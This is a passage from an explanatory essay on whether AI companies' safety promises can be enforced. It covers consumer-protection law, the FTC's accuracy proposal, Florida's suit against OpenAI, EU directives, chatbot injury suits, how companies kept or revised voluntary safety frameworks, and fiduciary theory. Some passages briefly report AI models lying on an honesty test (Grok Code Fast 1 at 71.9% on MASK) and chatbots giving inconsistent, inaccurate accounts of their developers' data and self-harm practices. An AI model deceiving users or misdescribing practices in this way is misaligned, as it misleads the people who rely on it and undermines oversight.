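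Barnes received a personal assurance, which most users of AI products don't get. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court considered a promise to the public. Yolo made an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat, and told every new user that it would ban and identify anyone who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old in Oregon, received abusive messages through the app and tried to find out who sent them. He died by suicide in 2020. His family and three other users alleged that Yolo never unmasked anyone. The court noted that the company had at most ten employees for an estimated ten million users.

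The court blocked claims that Yolo's anonymous design made it a defective product, but allowed claims that the company had misrepresented what it would do, comparing Yolo's promise to Yahoo's. The plaintiffs still had to prove those claims, which were not based on contract or estoppel. Even so, the decision is probably the most useful precedent for users of AI products, because it suggests that a company may have to answer for a safety promise made to millions of people. It helps users far more with a specific promise, such as "we will ban abusive users", than with a vague one, such as "we take safety seriously". Section 230 may also matter less for chatbots, since the company's own model writes the answers.

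### Promises made to someone else

People can occasionally enforce a contract they are not party to. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's supreme court held that an outsider must show that she would benefit from the contract and that providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties. Letting her sue must also fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations.

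A user might try to enforce the usage policies that a deployer accepts when it builds on a developer's model. Suppose the policy requires the deployer to tell people they are talking to an AI, and the deployer doesn't. The rule benefits users, so the user has some argument for enforcing it. But the developer also wrote the policy to protect its own reputation, and business contracts often include a clause that denies outsiders any right to sue.

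Pledges to governments are harder to enforce in this way. The White House pledges were not an exchange, since the companies received nothing definite in return. Even a signed agreement with the government might not let users sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let public health facilities sue drug manufacturers for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. The agreements protected these facilities, but the Court held that private suits would undermine the government's control of the programme.

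### Deception

Consumer protection law has fewer of these obstacles. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, enforces it. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was misled. The FTC also doesn't need a contract, consideration or proof that someone read the whole document.

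The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* argues that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges on this basis. Senior officials of seven companies publicly affirmed the pledges, and at least some of the companies repeated them on their websites. Some pledges were vague, but others, such as testing models inside and outside the company, were definite enough to act on at once. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It judges a claim by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording doesn't necessarily protect the company.

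This argument is sound but limited, because a pledge to a president isn't obviously a claim to consumers. The FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to affect what people bought or used, which is easier if the company made the same promise in its advertising. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have rarely ruled on how far the theory extends.

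The FTC's past AI cases mostly concern ordinary sales claims. It has acted against companies that overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, the abilities of a "robot lawyer", and the performance of facial recognition and weapons scanners. A developer's false claim to have run a safety test would fit this pattern, but its failure to make AI "benefit humanity" would not.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive statements, but consumers cannot sue under it, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money. State laws fill much of this gap. Every state has its own version of Section 5, enforced by its attorney general, and most let consumers sue as well.

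Strictly enforcing voluntary promises may encourage AI developers to promise less, unless another law requires them to publish specifics, as new statutes on safety frameworks do. A company that publishes a detailed safety framework gives regulators more to check, and has more promises it could breach, than one that publishes only slogans.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a much broader theory of deception. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers companies that steer a model's output towards undisclosed aims. President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue such a statement in Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025.

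Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) is probably the fullest public summary of the FTC's proposal. The FTC's premise is that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask and expect. A company could therefore be deceiving consumers if it secretly trains a model to put another aim first. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it regards as historical injustices. Ordinary hallucinations, in which a model makes things up because of its technical limits, would not count as deception, but misleading statements about how often they happen could.

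A company could avoid liability by telling users about its aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change their expectations, and a sentence in the terms of service might not be. In Claude's constitution, for example, Anthropic publicly ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness, but few users will have read an 80-page document written for a model.

The FTC also applies its theory to state law. It objects in particular to Colorado's AI Act, revised in May 2026, which can make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. According to an extract from the proposal, Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its model this way may be deceiving consumers even when it is only trying to obey a state law. The FTC thinks federal law may override state laws that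 require such conduct, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026).

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), consumer and civil liberties groups that support FTC action against false claims about technology, argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Developers have to choose which answers a model should prefer, so it has no neutral version they could restore. The groups compare the proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice admitting their bias.

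They also dispute that consumers expect the same thing from every model. The FTC quotes xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which are different promises. The FTC cites no survey of what users believe. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, challenges the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

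Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing when a company has made a specific claim about its model, but weaker when the FTC infers a general promise of accuracy from the sale of a chatbot and then decides which answers break it. The three groups would prefer to require factual disclosures, such as the hidden instructions that companies give their models. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind.

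The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, with a deadline of 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to persuade a court that the company had broken Section 5.

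### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The most direct test of an AI company's safety claims is a lawsuit Florida filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, and advertisements that present ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and useful for managing healthcare.

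The state alleges that the product did not match these claims because the free version had no age verification and parents could get alerts only if they had linked their child's account to theirs, and then only in "limited situations". The advertisements also included no warning that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI tells users in its terms to check ChatGPT's answers, but that may not be enough if the advertisements left a different overall impression. The claim about safety as a mission is probably too vague to succeed alone, but the claims about teenagers are more specific and concern a feature that parents care about.

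The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation and breaches of the state's consumer protection law, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida is seeking an injunction, damages, disgorgement and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. The attorney general alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of Florida users under 13. If a court found 20,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, the penalties would total $200 million.

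So far the parties have argued mainly about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy, but the state says it is suing only under Florida law. In September, the federal court sent the case back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), it did so because a state consumer claim doesn't become a federal case merely by relying on a breach of federal law.

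On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and nobody has yet had to prove the allegations at trial.

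### European rules on public statements

European consumers may not need to show that a safety promise was part of the contract. The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) requires a digital service to have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect. Under Article 8, those expectations depend partly on the supplier's public statements, "particularly in advertising or labelling". If an AI company advertises that its chatbot blocks sexual content for teenagers, that claim can help determine what the company has to deliver.

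The article also covers statements by businesses earlier in the supply chain. A deployer can therefore be responsible for what the developer has said about the model, even if the deployer never repeated it. The deployer has three defences: that it didn't know of the statement and couldn't reasonably have known, that someone had corrected the statement before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision. The third defence would often defeat a claim based on a technical safety framework, because few people read one before choosing a chatbot.

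The directive applies to paid services and to many free ones for which consumers provide personal data. If the service falls short, the consumer can ask the trader to fix it and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. A trader cannot avoid these duties with a general "as is" clause. It can agree on a lower standard for a particular feature only if it specifically tells the consumer and the consumer separately accepts. Claims for damages depend mostly on national law.

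Under Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29), a company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if it has advertised that the code binds it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, so "We will publish test results within 30 days of release" could qualify, but an aspiration such as "We aim to be transparent" could not. The breach must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision.

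It is less clear whether a developer's own safety framework counts as a code. The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules for traders who commit to following it, which fits an industry code better than one company's policy. But Article 6 separately prohibits misleading consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments", so a false claim about a company's own framework could still break the law. A 2019 amendment also requires EU countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation.

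### Injury suits that need no promise

Negligence and product liability claims do not depend on a promise. Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

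In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury considered the claims, and the judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

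Published safety documents can also serve as evidence, as in a similar case against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in California that August. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had loosened its guidelines on conversations about suicide before their son's death. They can use the guidelines as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and of a safer way to respond, without having to show that the guidelines were a promise to Adam. A jury can consider a company's own policy when deciding what counts as reasonable care, but the policy does not determine the answer by itself.

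In its defence, OpenAI cited a different document, its terms of use, which prohibit users from bypassing safety measures and tell them not to treat the output as their only source of truth. Standard terms that give users little to enforce can therefore still help the company when a user is injured.

That defence is much weaker against people who never accepted the terms. Three suits in federal court concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. Florida's complaint alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate his gun. In October 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that it is not liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's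 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system can claim under it without proving that the company was careless, and the company cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

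## Have AI companies kept commitments that nobody could enforce?

Few safety promises are likely to reach a court, so users and the public mostly have to trust companies to keep them. Since 2023, AI companies have made many voluntary commitments, public pledges that no law required and that set no penalty for breaking them. Companies have generally kept these pledges when doing so was easy or good for business, but several have delayed, disputed what a pledge meant or rewritten it when keeping it was a burden.

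### The White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed the original wording. The pledge to research risks to society, for example, became four indicators. One was whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To earn that point, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

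The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so people can identify them | 92% | 14 |
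| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 1 |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% | 1 |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% | 2 |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% | 2 |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
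| Protect model weights from theft | 23% | 0 or 1 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The last row is uncertain because the paper gives Palantir 100% for weight security in its table but 0% in its text. With the lower score, the average falls to 17%. The 92% in the first row is slightly inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%.

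The study measures public disclosure, so a company that had kept every promise but published nothing would have scored zero. That matters most for security, where a company may have good reasons not to disclose what it does. But one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports, and a company that didn't publish them broke it. The 64% for public reporting is therefore probably the best measure of whether the companies kept their word. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations.

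Some companies may have scored low without breaking a promise. The first seven companies' pledges covered future models more powerful than any then on the market, and the later signatories' pledges covered models more powerful than their own best. A company that never built such a model had promised very little. But Wang and colleagues scored contradictory behaviour generously. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

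It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies found the pledges easy to make. The researchers recommend that six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they have done and what they changed because of it.

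### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. About half of them had also signed the White House pledges. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

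Many companies met that deadline. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during the Paris summit, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. xAI's framework was mostly placeholders, and the company published a fuller version six months late.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. One of the most detailed recent assessments, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. It examines cases at four companies instead of scoring every signatory, so it shows how frameworks can fail but not how often they do. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or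 updated frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effect remained uncertain.

The clearest breach was at xAI. In August 2025, its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

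### Promises about users' welfare

The pledges to governments mostly concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, examined promises that matter more directly to individual users. They asked an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek the same five questions, including what the model does when a user mentions self-harm and whether the company trains on personal data. They compared the answers with the companies' websites and technical documents.

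The models' answers often didn't match the companies' websites or each other. OpenAI's website says the company uses personal data, but GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in. GPT-5 answered that OpenAI may train on them unless users opt out. DeepSeek's older model denied that the company trained on users' data, but its newer model confirmed it. Aaronson and Moreno found no self-harm policy on xAI's website, but Grok 4 described a detailed procedure and said it used this "every single time" the risk was genuine and imminent.

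A chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its developer's practices, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. They also asked the chatbots to describe how they would treat a user in distress but didn't test how they actually do, which may be quite different. Their study is better evidence that users can't reliably find out what a company has promised. The technical documents had little connection to the terms of use, and none of the four companies named a person responsible for users' welfare.

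Aaronson and Moreno did find some improvement. Most of the newer models gave more specific answers about how to respond to users at risk, which suggests that companies had changed their training as concern grew. OpenAI also set up an expert council on well-being, but only after Adam Raine's parents had sued and the FTC had begun an inquiry, so this improvement is not evidence that trust alone is enough.

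### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each specifying safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

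Anthropic reported on its version history page in October 2024 that it had broken some of its own rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The public knows about these small broken promises because Anthropic disclosed them.

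A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. Its third safety level required security against theft of a model's weights, but made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exception to cover sophisticated insiders in general and any state-compromised insider. It called the revision minor, but the revision made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put safeguards of this level into use.

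The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

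Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't call the risk low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the company said that American politics had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness. Third, it said that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

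Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to pause. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, commits the company to delaying development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

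### Was it a broken promise?

A company breaks a promise when it acts against the wording in force at the time, as xAI apparently did. It is different if the company first changes the wording publicly, under a right it had reserved. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the original policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise it. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

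Anthropic has the better argument on the wording of the policy. It announced and explained the change, and says it did so before its models reached the higher levels. But this defence makes the pledge look like what contract law calls an illusory promise, which would mean that Anthropic never promised very much.

The critics have a stronger case if the pledge was a covenant in the ethical sense, because then what matters is whether people trusted it and whether the company benefited from their trust. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Some of them may well have had the promise to pause in mind. Anthropic had also promised governments at Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. It can redraw those thresholds, but its right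 to revise its own policy doesn't obviously extend to a pledge it made to others.

Anthropic has behaved better since the rewrite than many critics expected. One of its nonbinding goals was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders it pays to find them. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early.

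On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic can make it continue the pause, which is too recent to show how long the company will hold back when competitors don't.

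### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company not to release a model whose risk was still above "medium" with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The reason was again competition, but OpenAI set out this exception before it needed to use it and promised to announce any adjustment publicly.

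The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about what the framework already required. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. A court would settle a disagreement like this over a contract, but OpenAI had the final say on what its own promise meant.

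Google DeepMind's framework has become less exact about when the company must test its models. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test them after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. By early 2026, the framework instead required testing when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The later wording may be more sensible, since a model can improve suddenly between scheduled tests, but it leaves more to the company's judgement.

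Google soon had to apply it. On 12 February 2026, the company released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If Google did the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but users had only Google's word that it did them.

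After employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. It removed the promise in February 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford thinks the change may have been justified, but points out that companies often make bold promises while the public is watching and quietly retreat from them later.

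### The case for promises that can change

Developers wrote their first safety frameworks before anyone knew which tests would work or which safeguards were practical. Binding promises might have held them to their mistakes. Wildeford compares these frameworks to aviation safety practices, which airlines adopted voluntarily and regulators later turned, in many cases, into law. AI frameworks have partly followed that path. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Several governments now require developers to publish such frameworks.

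A promise that a company can't revise may also make the company less honest. Karnofsky says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a less careful company might. Anthropic could also have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so weakly that it was sure to meet them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

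Revisable pledges may also be more ambitious, since a company that faces no penalty for falling short has less reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. For example, Anthropic's list of measures for the whole industry goes well beyond its own plans, and its lawyers might not have let it publish that list as a binding commitment. But because a company can drop such pledges without penalty, it also risks little by making them, so outsiders learn less from them about what the company will do.

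### Competition

Amodei argues that competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those employers then take more interest in the same practices. This kind of competition probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing a framework. Getting companies to delay a profitable model for a long time would be much harder.

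Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model three months early, but doing so would break a pledge and cost it $100 million in lost customers and staff. It would be $400 million better off breaking the pledge. Revising the pledge first might damage trust even less. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer can also argue that waiting would do little to protect the public. Every developer can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited.

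Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because their investors wouldn't accept the cost. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later gave a similar explanation for the 2026 rewrite, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This claim gives companies an excuse, but their behaviour is consistent with it.

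Public pressure can deter a company from breaking a pledge, but only if people would find out. Anthropic now commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether the results were safe. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic gives subscribers advance notice of a price rise, but a new version of the policy can take effect on the day it is published.

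The newest pledge relies even more openly on trust. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, which Congress might later write into law. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". Unlike the 2023 pledges, which set up no way to monitor compliance, the accord includes independent audits. How much the audits help the public will depend on whether the auditors can publish their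 findings.

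## Is a fiduciary duty more than an unwritten contract term?

Companies can rewrite their voluntary pledges, so a user who wants a firmer commitment has to look to the law, which might give her a contract term or a fiduciary duty to rely on. Legal scholars disagree about how different the two are. Some hold that a fiduciary duty is only a term the parties would have put in their contract if they had thought of it, in which case a developer could reduce or remove the duty by drafting different terms of service. Others hold that the duty comes from the power one person has over another's affairs, so wording alone can't remove it.

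### Why contracts have gaps

Practically all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't specify what the parties must do in every situation that might arise. According to Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, this is because nobody can foresee everything, and it would cost too much to write instructions even for everything people can foresee. For example, if a user asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, the terms could prohibit the company from accepting money to recommend a brand, but they couldn't list the right answer for every budget, purpose and future laptop.

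The parties can leave a gap. If a dispute arises, a court fills it with a default rule, which applies unless the parties agreed otherwise. Alternatively, they can give one side discretion and let a court review afterwards how that side used it. Smith and Lee point out in *Fiduciary Discretion* that all contractual relationships involve some discretion. When a client hires an expert, though, discretion is the whole purpose of the arrangement. A client needs a lawyer largely because she cannot work out exactly what to argue herself.

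Discretion creates what economists call an agency problem, in which one person makes choices that affect another, their interests differ, and the person affected can't fully observe the choices. Paying for results helps only a little. In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent on a 5% commission could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with $100 of extra work. The owner would want that work done, but the agent would earn only $50 from it. And if the house doesn't sell, the owner can't easily tell whether the agent was lazy or the market was weak. Similarly, a user who gets a poor laptop recommendation can't easily tell whether the cause was a secret commission, a weak model or bad luck.

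Fiduciary law lets the expert act first, and a court can later decide whether she was loyal and careful in the circumstances. In effect, the court completes the contract afterward. Courts and legislatures have added narrower rules for problems that keep coming up. Trustees, for example, must keep records and hold the trust's property separately from their own. A trustee who finds a loophole in these rules must still satisfy the general duties of loyalty and care.

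### Duties as default terms

In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), Easterbrook and Fischel made the best-known case that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms. They wrote that people who look for something special about fiduciary relationships will fail because "there is nothing special to find". They argued that when a client can't specify what an expert should do, the expert promises loyalty and care instead of specific tasks. If they later disagree, the court should impose the terms the client and expert would have chosen if bargaining had cost them nothing.

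Easterbrook and Fischel's main evidence is how much fiduciary duties vary. Trustees have very strict duties. Company directors have a strong duty of loyalty to shareholders but a weak duty of care, since courts rarely second-guess business decisions. A bank has no duty of loyalty to a borrower and may lend to the borrower's competitor. Easterbrook and Fischel explain these differences by how hard it is to write detailed terms and check that the other side has followed them. A client can't judge a lawyer by the verdict, because good lawyers lose cases, whereas someone who buys shares through a broker gets a price set by the market. They argue that if the duties came from a moral principle such as honesty, one would expect them to be more uniform.

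They also warn that courts can't help people by imposing duties those people wouldn't pay for. If the law required every flat to have three bedrooms, some tenants would pay higher rent for a room they didn't want. Similarly, if a chatbot company had to test every product before recommending it, subscriptions would cost more. This is a sensible warning against very demanding duties, but it is less persuasive as a defence of existing terms of service, because people who never read the terms can't decide whether a lower price is worth what they give up.

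### Duties with their own basis

Deborah DeMott's *Beyond Metaphor* (1988) is among the best-known replies to the contractual view, which others had put forward before 1993. DeMott regards fiduciary obligation as a device that lets courts control one person's discretion where the relationship calls for it. She has also written that fiduciary relationships are too varied to share a single essence. Easterbrook and Fischel reply that this leaves her without a theory. Tamar Frankel, whose *Fiduciary Law* appeared in 2011, starts from entrustment, the handing over of power for a particular service.

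Paul Miller's *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* defines a fiduciary as someone who exercises discretionary power over another person's significant practical interests. By power he means a kind of authority, not just influence or skill. When a lawyer settles a case for a client, she exercises the client's legal capacity to settle. Because that capacity belongs to the client, the lawyer may use it only for the client. In the abstract of a 2014 chapter, reprinted by the law blog Juris Diversitas (2013), Miller insists that the fiduciary relationship is both definable and distinctive. His definition is narrow, and it is disputed whether AI developers hold this sort of power over their users.

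Miller has several objections to Easterbrook and Fischel. Parents are fiduciaries of their children, and a court can appoint a guardian for someone who never agreed to anything, so the duty can exist without a contract. Judges also normally impose the duty because they find that the relationship is fiduciary, not because they interpret a contract to include it. Most importantly, nobody made the bargain that Easterbrook and Fischel describe. A real agreement binds people because they consented to it, and a judge's view of what reasonable people would have agreed to doesn't have the same authority.

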